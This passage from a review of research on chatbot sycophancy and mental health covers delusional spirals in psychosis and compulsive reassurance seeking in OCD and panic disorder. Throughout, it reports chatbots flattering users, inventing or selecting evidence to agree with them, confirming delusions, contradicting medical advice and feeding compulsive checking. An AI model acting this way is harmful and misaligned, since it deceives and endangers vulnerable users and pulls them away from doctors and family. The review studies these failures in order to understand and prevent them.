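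Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the order of messages doesn't prove causation. A shared topic could produce much of the same pattern, because a person and a chatbot discussing telepathy will both write about telepathy. The labeling may also have contributed, since Gemini judged each message with the three previous ones as context and may have been more likely to count a vague "yes, exactly" as delusional after a delusional reply. The labels also record what people wrote, which may not reflect how firmly they believed it.

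### A model of a perfectly rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether only gullible or unwell users fall into delusional spirals. They modeled a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

Suppose a woman wonders whether a new phone mast is causing her headaches. The mast is in fact harmless, and she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

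1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the mast is harmful, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of information, perhaps a study and a news story. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot chooses one thing to tell her.
4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

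In the third step, the chatbot follows one of two strategies. Under the impartial strategy, it picks one of the two items at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic strategy, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to. The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that it uses the sycophantic strategy in a given round. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% as a rough guide to real models.

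A sycophantic chatbot supports her whether she says the mast is harmful or harmless. It has no goal of persuading her that the mast is harmful. She doesn't know this, and treats every reply as impartial.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. An item suggesting harm has a probability of 3/5 if the mast is harmful and 2/5 if it is harmless, so it multiplies her odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. Her odds start at 1 to 1. One such item raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, and a second raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An item suggesting the mast is harmless cancels one suggesting harm.

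Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. That requires odds of at least 99 to 1, which the user reaches when confirming items outnumber disconfirming ones by 12, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. Only 40% of its replies support the false belief, and the chance that these ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

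A chatbot that can invent evidence can obviously do more harm, so Chandra and colleagues also tested one that reports only true items but chooses which one to report. When the woman says the mast is harmful, this chatbot can support her claim only if at least one of its two items does. The chance of that is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she says the mast is harmless, its reply supports the false belief that the mast is harmful only if both items do, which happens 16% of the time.

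The more she believes the false claim, the more often she hears support for it. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, and let p be her confidence that the mast is harmful. The chance that the next reply supports her fear is then 0.16 + 0.48p, which passes one half when p is about 71%. Above this turning point, the replies on average move her further from the truth, while below it they move her closer. If the chance of sycophancy in each round, π, is only 0.5, the turning point rises to about 92%. If π is less than about 0.42, there is no turning point, and she can spiral only through a run of misleading items.

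The next table shows the share of undecided users who would eventually pass 99% if the conversation never ended, calculated from these settings. The shares are somewhat lower with a limit of 100 rounds.

| Chatbot | Never sycophantic (π = 0) | Half the time (π = 0.5) | Always (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| Can report only true items | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

### Do honest chatbots or warned users solve it?

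Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced delusional spirals but didn't eliminate them. Even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, users spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic chatbot that made up claims, at every rate above zero. Agreement therefore does harm beyond that of false information alone.

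They then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but didn't tell her how often, so she had to estimate that rate, π, together with the truth about the mast. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, the warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Spirals declined from 0.6 upwards because the user soon notices when a chatbot agrees with whatever she says. She then discounts its replies and stays near 50% on whether the mast is harmless, so she avoids a delusion but doesn't learn the truth.

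With both protections in place, spirals were still rarer than among unwarned users, but the chatbot restricted to true items misled warned users more often than the one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truth is harder to detect. A chatbot limited to true items sometimes has to disagree with the user, which makes it look impartial.

Warnings may work less well on real people than on this ideal reasoner. Chandra and colleagues cite chat transcripts from two men whose stories appeared in the press. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men grew more confident in these beliefs even after they began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

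### How far the model applies

The model shows that a spiral can happen without faulty reasoning. Whether real spirals happen this way depends on how realistic its assumptions are. Some of them make the estimated risk too high, and others make it too low.

The starting point of 50% is a big assumption, because few people are undecided about whether they have, for example, invented faster-than-light travel. A user who starts out 99% sure of the truth needs 23 net confirmations to become 99% sure of the opposite, and at first she will nearly always state the true view, which a sycophantic chatbot will then support. The model therefore explains how a doubt could grow into a firm belief better than it explains the origin of a bizarre idea. Some of the users Moore and colleagues studied arrived at their ideas through fiction or role-play, which the model leaves out.

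The question in the model also has only two answers. Someone whose friend hasn't replied could consider other explanations, such as a dead phone, a busy day or a lost message, and a chatbot that listed those would neither agree with the person nor contradict them. A model with two answers also can't represent how delusions grow. In the chat records, users and chatbots added new theories, powers and enemies as the conversations continued.

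In the model, the woman mentions the harmful mast only as often as she believes in it. This assumption probably makes the model too optimistic for people in distress. A frightened person is likely to bring up the fear far more often, because the fear is why she's asking. If she mentioned nothing else, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true items would support the fear 64% of the time from the first round. Her belief in the danger would almost certainly pass 99% eventually, even if she thought it unlikely at first.

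The most important omission is other people. The woman gets all her evidence from the chatbot, with no doctor to consult and no friend who objects. The same arithmetic gives an idea of how much other people could help. If a user is nearly certain of the false belief, and the chatbot reports only true items but is sycophantic half the time, 52% of its replies support the belief and 48% oppose it. An impartial item from anywhere else is right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, so its average push towards the truth is five times as strong as a reply's average push towards the false belief. One such item for every five replies would cancel the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot were sycophantic every time, it would take seven items for every five replies.

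This only works if she hears the outside evidence and gives it the same weight. Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The user who brought articles to the chatbot had outside evidence but let the chatbot judge it.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, which seems too strong. The model's unwarned user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that every reply is impartial new evidence. A stubborn or bored person who ignores half of what the chatbot writes could resist it better. The team tested no people, so the "cause" in the paper's title refers only to causation within the model. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeable chatbots make people more certain of their attitudes, which supports one step in the model's explanation, but they studied ordinary opinions, not delusions.

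### How chatbots answer simulated delusional users

Researchers can't ethically make people delusional to test a chatbot, so they write the user's part themselves. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called psychosis-bench. According to Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, it has 16 scenarios, loosely based on press reports, in which a delusion develops over a conversation. Au Yeung and colleagues rated how far each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it helped with something harmful, and whether it offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting that the user seek help.

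Every model failed some of the time, and more often when the signs of delusion were subtle. Claude 4 did best on all three measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst. Larger models weren't necessarily less sycophantic, which suggests that developers have to work on the problem directly. These models are now out of date, so the ranking matters less than the large gap in results between developers working at the same time with similar technology.

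A study by Elaine Shen and colleagues, published in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, compared several versions of ChatGPT. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that raters judged most replies to ordinary control messages completely appropriate, but found problems much more often in replies to messages with psychotic content. Newer versions did somewhat better. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that the researchers still considered every version's failure rate unacceptable for clinical or public health use.

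Shen's team scored single replies, which may miss the worst of the problem. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, and that testers should follow whole conversations. Mehta and colleagues' results also support this approach. If a chatbot's earlier messages shape its later ones, a useful test would start from a conversation that has already gone wrong and check whether the model can recover. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real delusional conversations to do this.

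Even a good test of a chatbot's replies doesn't measure how they affect someone who is ill. Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails in therapy, so a chatbot could score well by disagreeing and still not help the user.

### Does the illness come first?

Chatbots may mostly reveal or color an illness that is already under way. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that patients in earlier decades believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages. Someone who is becoming psychotic builds delusions from whatever is around, which today often includes a chatbot.

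Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. If one in 5,000 developed psychosis each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 140,000 people, and many of them would have chat records full of their delusions. Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. A person in mania, a state of abnormally high energy and little need for sleep, may write to a chatbot all night.

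Unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with someone who thinks the newsreader is talking about him. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this ability is new, and they consider sycophancy hazardous because treatment depends on balancing support with gentle confrontation.

Individual cases show how hard it is to separate the causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. She had no history of psychosis, but UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes several risk factors: prescription stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, recent sleep loss, and intensive chatbot use. Her chat records show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy.

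Her delusions went away after a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became psychotic again and went back to the hospital. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively. The two changes in medication could account for the relapse, so we can't tell from it whether her chatbot use contributed.

In two other published cases, something other than the chatbot seems to have started the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already in treatment for psychosis, with limited improvement after six weeks, when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*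 (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania it attributes to substances. A chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

A chatbot can do harm without having started an illness. Many people hold odd beliefs and live normally. Mehta and colleagues point out that such beliefs become a clinical problem when a person is very sure of them, thinks about them constantly and is distressed by them. A chatbot that agrees could make someone surer, and because it is always available, it could keep the conversation going all night. A friend who got a call at four in the morning about coded messages might phone the caller's parents, but a chatbot will usually just reply again. A chatbot that contradicts a doctor could also delay treatment, whatever caused the psychosis.

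The largest clinical search so far comes from Denmark. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. These terms appeared in 126 patients' notes. For 38 of these patients, two assessors agreed that the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, most often involving delusions (11 patients). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

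Thirty-eight out of nearly 54,000 is less than one in a thousand, but it doesn't show how common the harm is, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg and says part of the rise over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The team stresses that the study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm. "Compatible with harm" is a weak criterion, and nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

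Clinicians' tallies have similar problems. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who saw seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, including some with no earlier mental illness. Those with no earlier illness fit least well with the idea that chatbots only shape an existing condition. But early signs of psychosis are easy to miss, so some of them may already have been getting ill before the conversations.

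*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The reports don't amount to proof, but chat records and case reports show chatbots supporting delusions and arguing against evidence or medical advice, which makes it likely that some chatbots have worsened delusions in vulnerable people. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker. Dated chat records could help if clinicians routinely collected them from patients with a first episode of psychosis, since they would often show whether the strange ideas or the heavy chatbot use came first.

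## Repeated reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) can't stay sure of a belief for long, which is almost the opposite of the problem in a delusional spiral, where users become too sure of one. OCD involves obsessions (unwanted thoughts, urges or images that keep returning) and compulsions (things a person does to reduce the distress). About 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, according to *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026).

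Asking someone to confirm that nothing is wrong can be a compulsion, like washing hands or checking locks, and it is probably the easiest one to carry out with a chatbot.

### The reassurance cycle

Suppose a man sits down at work and pictures the gas stove at home with a burner still lit. That image is the obsession. He becomes anxious and texts his wife. She replies that she saw him turn the stove off, and he relaxes. Twenty minutes later he wonders whether she was thinking of yesterday, and the anxiety returns. He texts again to ask if she is sure it was this morning.

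Her second answer is as true as her first, but its effect may wear off sooner. One reason is that some people struggle to tolerate even a remote possibility of harm. *Mechanistic Non-Response After Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* points out that correcting such a person's estimate of the risk may not be enough. If the man can't bear any chance of a fire, learning that the chance is one in a million rather than one in a thousand won't help him much.

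Wang's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, draws two further explanations from clinical research. The wife's answer can act as a safety behaviour, because the husband may credit it when nothing goes wrong. He also gets used to leaving the judgement to her, so he trusts his own memory of turning the knob less.

People with OCD often seek reassurance covertly, and they press harder when an answer doesn't feel certain enough. The man might write "Everything OK at home?" and check the reply for signs of a fire. Clinicians call it accommodation when relatives answer such questions. When families do this, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well, though severe symptoms probably also make relatives more likely to give in.

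### Why treatment withholds reassurance

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient deliberately faces whatever sets off the obsession and refrains from the compulsion. In this case, the man would turn the stove off once and leave the house without texting anyone.

Therapists used to explain the treatment mainly by habituation, the gradual fading of fear during exposure. Many now favor a theory called inhibitory learning, which holds that exposure teaches a person to link an unchecked stove with nothing bad happening. This new link competes with the old one between an unchecked stove and a fire, and can suppress it without erasing it.

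The second link is thought to grow through expectancy violation, the gap between what a person predicts and what happens. Suppose the man puts the chance of a fire at 60% as he leaves, then comes home to an intact kitchen. In the simplest mathematical models of learning, each experience shifts an expectation by a fixed fraction of the gap. If that fraction is 0.3, a gap of 60 points lowers his expectation by 18 points, to 42%. But if a text from his wife has already lowered his expectation to 5% for the afternoon, the gap is only 5 points, and the intact kitchen lowers his expectation by just 1.5 points. The text's effect has worn off by the next morning, and he leaves the house almost as frightened as before.

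These figures are invented, and real learning is more complicated, but they illustrate why a therapist might ask the patient's wife to stop answering even though her answers are true.

### Therapeutic friction and three ways to lose it

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) applies this theory to chatbots. It uses the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that corrective learning depends on. This friction comes from the patient's surroundings. A patient may be able to tolerate doubt but won't use that ability if something answers every question immediately.

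Five properties of a source determine how much friction it leaves:

- how quickly an answer arrives
- how far it settles the doubt instead of qualifying it
- how closely it fits the particular fear
- what it costs to obtain
- how many times a person can get it before the source declines

Zaboski and colleagues say that never getting an answer would not be ideal either, and that clinicians have to judge how much friction is right. They think a husband who answered instantly, with total confidence and without limit would do the same damage as a chatbot.

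They propose three routes by which a chatbot could reduce friction. First, it could act as a "supernormal stimulus", an exaggerated version of something an animal already responds to. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. A relative offering reassurance can only draw on what they know, and may hesitate. A chatbot often sounds surer, and the user can ask it to rephrase its answer until it addresses their exact doubt. It can tell the man that if he remembers the click of the knob, the gas is almost certainly off, even though it has never seen his stove.

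Sycophancy can also reinforce the fear. If a patient asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV, a chatbot may accept that the door handle is a threat, list unlikely ways the infection could have happened, and add reassurance. The patient then still believes the prediction that treatment was supposed to disprove.

The third route is "digital accommodation", in which the chatbot takes over a relative's role in the disorder. Relatives may get tired, refuse to continue, or agree to take part in treatment. A chatbot doesn't reliably recognize that a question is part of an illness, and a therapist can't recruit it as they could a relative.

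The first and third routes overlap, since both depend on the user being able to ask again. The first also requires chatbots to sound more certain than people do, and how certain they sound varies between products. Zaboski and colleagues accept this, and note that by their account a model that hedges should do less harm.

Repeated reassurance from chatbots is likely to be the biggest problem in OCD. It is also likely to be a problem in body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, because people can upload a photograph and ask about it repeatedly. It should matter much less in compulsive hair pulling, where relief comes mostly from the pulling itself rather than from reassurance.

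### What would count against the theory

No study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on, as Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge. They base their argument on the similarity between a chatbot and an accommodating relative.

To make the idea testable, they are developing a clinician interview of 20 to 30 minutes. It records how many hours a patient spends with chatbots but leaves them out of the scores, because the team thinks the purpose of use matters more. The interview rates five domains:

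- **Emotional Reliance** covers using the chatbot to express or manage feelings.
- **Reassurance and Checking** covers using it to settle doubts. One of the questions is "How do you know when to stop?"
- **Anthropomorphic Attribution** covers believing that it has a mind, for instance apologizing to it to repair harm. Saying "please" doesn't count.
- **Epistemic Trust** covers treating its answers as true even when a doctor disagrees.
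- **Displacement** covers what the patient has given up. Someone who uses a chatbot all day but has given up nothing scores zero.

Each domain has four items scored from 0 to 4, and the clinician reads the domain averages as a profile without adding them up. Nobody knows yet whether the five domains are distinct or whether two clinicians would score the same patient similarly. The team is running a first study of both questions.

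Zaboski and colleagues also list six predictions, with a test for each and the result that would disconfirm it.

| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns faster after a chatbot's reassurance than after a person's | Compare matched episodes in the same patient's daily life | The urge takes as long or longer to return after the chatbot |
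| The answer's properties cause the effect, whoever supplies it | Vary certainty, fit, delay and limits on repeats through a single channel | The properties make no difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
| Sycophantic replies reduce expectancy violation | Insert a validating or non-committal reply between a patient's prediction and the outcome | Patients learn as much either way |
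| Cutting back on chatbot reassurance helps as much as cutting back on family accommodation | Randomly add limits on chatbot use to standard exposure treatment | The addition brings no further benefit |
| Chatbot use explains treatment results that adherence doesn't | Track reassurance episodes and symptoms weekly during treatment | No link remains after allowing for homework and effort in sessions |
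| The purpose of use predicts results better than the amount | Compare the five domain scores with counts of queries and time | Counts predict as well or better |

Testing the last prediction would mostly show how best to measure chatbot use, although the team describes it as the test of their central premise. Patients with more severe OCD might score high on Reassurance and Checking and also respond less well to treatment, even if the chatbot had no effect on them. The experiment on sycophantic replies and the randomized trial are more direct tests of whether chatbots cause harm.

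Other clinicians describe a similar mechanism. Golden and Aboujaoude argued in 2026, as Wang reports, that general-purpose chatbots can reinforce avoidance, reassurance seeking and "need-to-know" compulsions across anxiety disorders. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) has published a similar warning about the OCD cycle. The Academy of CBT's *Assessing AI Use in CBT* adds that easy access can make the cycle harder to notice. These accounts start from the same theory of anxiety, so their agreement adds little evidence.

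Avoidance can also extend to treatment. A clinical paper covered in PsyPost's *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* raises the concern that people who get quick comfort from a chatbot may put off seeing a professional. That is plausible, but long delays in diagnosing OCD predate ChatGPT. Barkhuff cites research from 2021 in which the average delay between first symptoms and diagnosis was often more than ten years.

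### How chatbots answer requests for reassurance

Wang collected about 1,900 Reddit posts and had GPT-5.4 pick out those that sought reassurance rather than information or a chance to vent. On a sample of 100 posts, the model agreed with three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. Wang then had four models each reply once to 360 of the posts, and GPT-5.4 labeled the replies.

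| Label | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives excessive certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Takes over the user's judgement | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Keeps the conversation going | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Admits uncertainty or its own limits | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Points out the reassurance seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

All four models usually gave people the certainty they asked for. Qwen and Gemma tended to give a definite answer and stop, while GPT-5.4 and Claude more often offered to continue, which could make it easier for people to ask again.

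GPT-5.4 graded its own replies as well as those of other models, so its own scores are somewhat suspect. The label "excessive certainty" can also apply to correct replies. One user with an intense fear of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked for reassurance that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly replied that it couldn't, but the reply still received the label. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the models were wrong.

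A larger test had more favorable results. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored the replies for concerning behavior. Of the five groups, simulated users with OCD received the least concerning replies, and those with psychosis or mania received the most concerning. Requests for reassurance or quick relief were also the least likely of six kinds of request to draw concerning replies. Replies to simulated users with OCD were more concerning when those users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with something risky.

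This is some evidence that chatbots handle OCD better than they handle delusions. But the conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and concern rose as they went on, though more slowly for OCD than for psychosis or mania. If reassurance does harm through repetition, as when someone asks about the same stove every morning for a month, a judge who reads a single conversation may miss the harm because most of the replies will look kind and sensible.

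### One hundred posts from an OCD forum

To study what people with OCD say about their own use of AI, Barkhuff searched a Reddit forum on OCD for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and took the first 100 suitable posts in order of relevance. Most dated from 2025. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear that a teacher would wrongly accuse the writer of cheating with it. Thirty-one described compulsions that involved AI, and 38 discussed AI and OCD more generally. Some posts fell into more than one group.

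People had three kinds of compulsion: they asked the chatbot for reassurance, confessed things to it to hear that they had done nothing terrible, or had it make decisions for them. One 23-year-old had asked ChatGPT which college major to choose and even what to do in old age. Many writers used clinical words such as "reassurance" and "confess", so they knew they were performing a compulsion, and many asked the forum how to stop.

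Several had moved their questions from people to the chatbot. The 23-year-old said the alternative was to keep asking their parents. Another writer had switched to ChatGPT for reassurance and suspected that friends now thought the OCD had improved, because the writer had stopped asking them questions. Those friends could no longer see how often the writer sought reassurance, and someone who believes a friend has recovered is unlikely to suggest treatment. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who asked chatbots for advice hadn't told anyone either.

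Another writer, who found it very hard to stop using ChatGPT for reassurance, said that Google searches were reassuring too but didn't get into the specifics. In Zaboski and colleagues' terms, ChatGPT's answers fit the fear more closely.

Some posts reported benefits. One person said that asking AI for reassurance always ended an OCD spiral, and another said that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, until they began to worry about who could read the conversations. Others considered using a chatbot to plan their exposure exercises. The theory predicts that reassurance will feel helpful at first, so these reports neither refute nor support it. It would still be unfair to dismiss every report of benefit as a symptom. We would need to know how these people were doing a few months later.

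ChatGPT also behaved inconsistently. One writer complained that it had stopped answering reassurance questions altogether, while another said AI had encouraged their compulsions.

Barkhuff concludes that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD, but her data are too weak to support that conclusion. She coded all the posts herself, drawing partly on her own experience of OCD, and had no second coder to check her judgements. The sample wasn't random, and a forum where members warn each other against seeking reassurance will attract people who regret doing it. The writers also reported their own diagnoses, and nobody measured their symptoms. The posts do establish that some people with OCD use chatbots compulsively, and that for some of them the chatbot has replaced family or friends as a source of reassurance. Barkhuff calls the study exploratory and asks for larger surveys.

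### Three years of panic attacks

Reassurance plays a similar part in panic disorder. A panic attack is a surge of intense fear that peaks within minutes, often with a racing heart, breathlessness or chest pain. Many people mistake these sensations for a heart attack, which frightens them more and makes the heart beat faster. People with panic disorder have repeated, unexpected attacks and then worry about the next one or change their lives to prevent it.

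In *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), the first author, a researcher in his twenties, studies his own use of ChatGPT between May 2023 and July 2026. He had already been diagnosed with panic disorder when he began. Throughout the study he saw a counsellor every month and could take a prescribed benzodiazepine, a fast-acting sedative, during bad attacks. For much of that time he also took a daily antidepressant.

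He kept 87 conversations about panic and related health worries, containing 3,328 messages. He reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms from these and other records. He used ChatGPT in 31 of the episodes, and the records show contact with another person in 16. He took the sedative without going to hospital in 25 and sought emergency care in two.

Explanations seem to have helped him most. In one episode his heart was racing and his hands and feet went numb. ChatGPT explained that fast breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling on both sides of the body. This didn't settle him at the time, and he went on to ask whether he was having a stroke. Over the following months, though, he met the same numbness more calmly, and he doesn't remember it troubling him after autumn 2025. (The same conversation mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which conflicts with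 current first-aid guidance.)

Seeing more readings also helped him. When his watch showed an odd reading, ChatGPT suggested checking the ones before and after it, which were normal. After one hospital visit, he followed its suggestion to wear a glucose monitor for several weeks, and then no longer had to guess whether low blood sugar was making him feel unwell.

Other exchanges gave him more to check. During an attack in May 2024, ChatGPT told him to slow his breathing. When he replied that he couldn't, it brought up warning signs and asked about his symptoms. After he took his sedative, it listed the drug's serious side effects. His panic had begun to ease by then, but he started watching his body for signs that the medicine was harming him.

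On another occasion he reported a blood pressure of 150/90, then nearly 160, and half an hour later "finally" 125/79. He had measured it more than 30 times. ChatGPT told him that this resembled anxious reassurance seeking and that he should stop. The records don't show whether he did.

In January 2026 he asked ChatGPT about his blood pressure after starting a new medicine. It gave him a sensible stopping point: he could stop worrying if his blood pressure stayed within a certain range for two to three days. When he immediately asked whether it was stable now, ChatGPT disregarded that stopping point, said that it was, and gave him a new set of criteria.

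Still, the chatbot sometimes objected. Of the 636 replies with one clear purpose, it used 114 mainly to reassure him and 97 mainly to try to interrupt his checking. It used another 207 to explain symptoms, 155 to check for danger and 63 to suggest something to do.

### Fewer calls to family and friends

In the later years he called friends and relatives much less often during attacks. He talked to ChatGPT first when symptoms felt mild, and still turned to people when he felt worse. One of them told him that his attacks left them tense, and that they might sleep poorly for days when he was away. He wanted to spare them some of that.

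They had helped him in ways that ChatGPT didn't. When he kept checking his heart rate, they encouraged him to take off his watch. They also reminded him of earlier attacks, changed the subject or stayed on the phone. He hadn't asked anyone to comment on the watch, and a chatbot that receives only what he types can't detect him looking at it.

He continued his professional care while using ChatGPT. He used it to prepare questions for his doctor, such as whether COVID-19 medicines might interact with his own, and became less afraid of taking his prescribed sedative. His counsellor agreed that ChatGPT could serve as a "medically knowledgeable friend" but worried that it might agree too readily and lead him to withdraw from people. The counsellor set him homework on how he had reacted to each attack. When he shared similar reflections with ChatGPT, it often comforted him or explained the symptoms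 but did not help him examine his reactions.

It's hard to say whether he called less because ChatGPT replaced the calls or because he was recovering. Full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, so he had less reason to call. He was also having treatment, which could explain the improvement without ChatGPT. By June 2026 he had got through symptoms around a concert with encouragement from his bandmates, without the chatbot or the sedative. At least in his case, three years of asking a chatbot for reassurance didn't prevent him from coping without it on that occasion.

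He was also an unusual user, with good medical care, several monitoring devices and research training. He chose, coded and translated all the material himself, and his co-authors didn't examine the private records. He reports some of the changes from memory.

### Fit, Closure and Continuity

Pan and colleagues conclude from the record that developers should judge a chatbot by what happens during a panic attack, after the chat ends and when symptoms return, as well as by the accuracy of each reply.

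Fit means that a person can use the advice in their present state. The man could read the instruction to slow his breathing and could type a reply, but he couldn't slow his breathing. A chatbot with better Fit would make it easy for him to say so, and would then offer something shorter or help him contact someone, instead of explaining the same exercise at greater length.

Closure means helping a person stop repeatedly checking or asking. If a doctor has told someone to measure their blood pressure, the chatbot should help them follow that plan without inventing its own thresholds. It should also avoid routinely ending its replies by asking for another symptom or reading.

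Continuity means that useful knowledge and human support remain available from one attack to the next. For example, he could use the explanation of numb hands later without asking again. A chatbot could also help someone choose whom to call and prepare a short account of what happened. It should then ask whether they reached anyone, because recommending a call doesn't ensure that they get help.

Closure is the riskiest of the three. Chest pain is sometimes a heart attack, and a chatbot that discourages another question could delay urgent care. The man's psychiatrist said that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely must first consider the risks, especially age and heart disease. Pan and colleagues want evaluations to check for such delays, but they haven't yet built or tested a chatbot based on their aims. Researchers have begun to test limits on repeated answers in other settings.

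### Agreement and availability

Someone who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle is afraid that they did and hopes to hear that they didn't. It is accurate to tell them that HIV doesn't spread this way, but a chatbot that treats the fear as reasonable and suggests a test just in case is being sycophantic.

That correct answer may be all the person needs the first time, but by the fifteenth it contains no new information and only brings relief, as with the student who kept asking about her heartbeat.

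*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalized anxiety disorder and depression, who tried to make ChatGPT less agreeable but kept it instantly available. She used it to draft emails, interpret her boyfriends' messages and predict whether graduate schools would accept her. She turned to it several times a day during uncertain periods but could go days without it in calmer ones.

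Hailey knew that chatbots flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers. She then asked whether it was just saying that. When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she trusted the answer more, but she kept asking for confirmation. Predictions about her applications increased her distress, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

Her instructions didn't end the reassurance seeking, which suggests that availability can sustain it without open flattery. The case can't prove this, because Armstrong didn't measure how agreeable the replies were, and a chatbot can announce a hard truth and then agree with the user. Hailey had also sought reassurance from other people long before she used ChatGPT. She told her therapist that she could no longer write a sentence without help, but on reflection thought she had lost confidence more than ability.

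A trial could separate the effects of sycophancy and instant availability by giving some patients a chatbot that accepts their fears and others one that answers accurately, and by limiting repeated questions for some patients in each group. Tests of Zaboski and colleagues' second and third predictions would each cover part of this design.

### Using a chatbot without feeding the cycle

Constant availability can also help treatment. A patient who feels an urge at midnight, when no therapist is available, could use a chatbot to rehearse how to respond. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how the patient decides to stop. A patient who asks for ten exposure exercises and then closes the app has finished a task, but if they keep revising the list until it feels "just right", revising it has probably become a compulsion, even though the list consists of therapy exercises.

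Chatbots may miss that difference. Sheppard Pratt, a psychiatric hospital, warns that they can't detect when a person is using exposure compulsively, for example by doing very intense exercises only to get rid of discomfort. Researchers also have little experience with chatbots that deliver exposure. Only one study in the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* included exposure.

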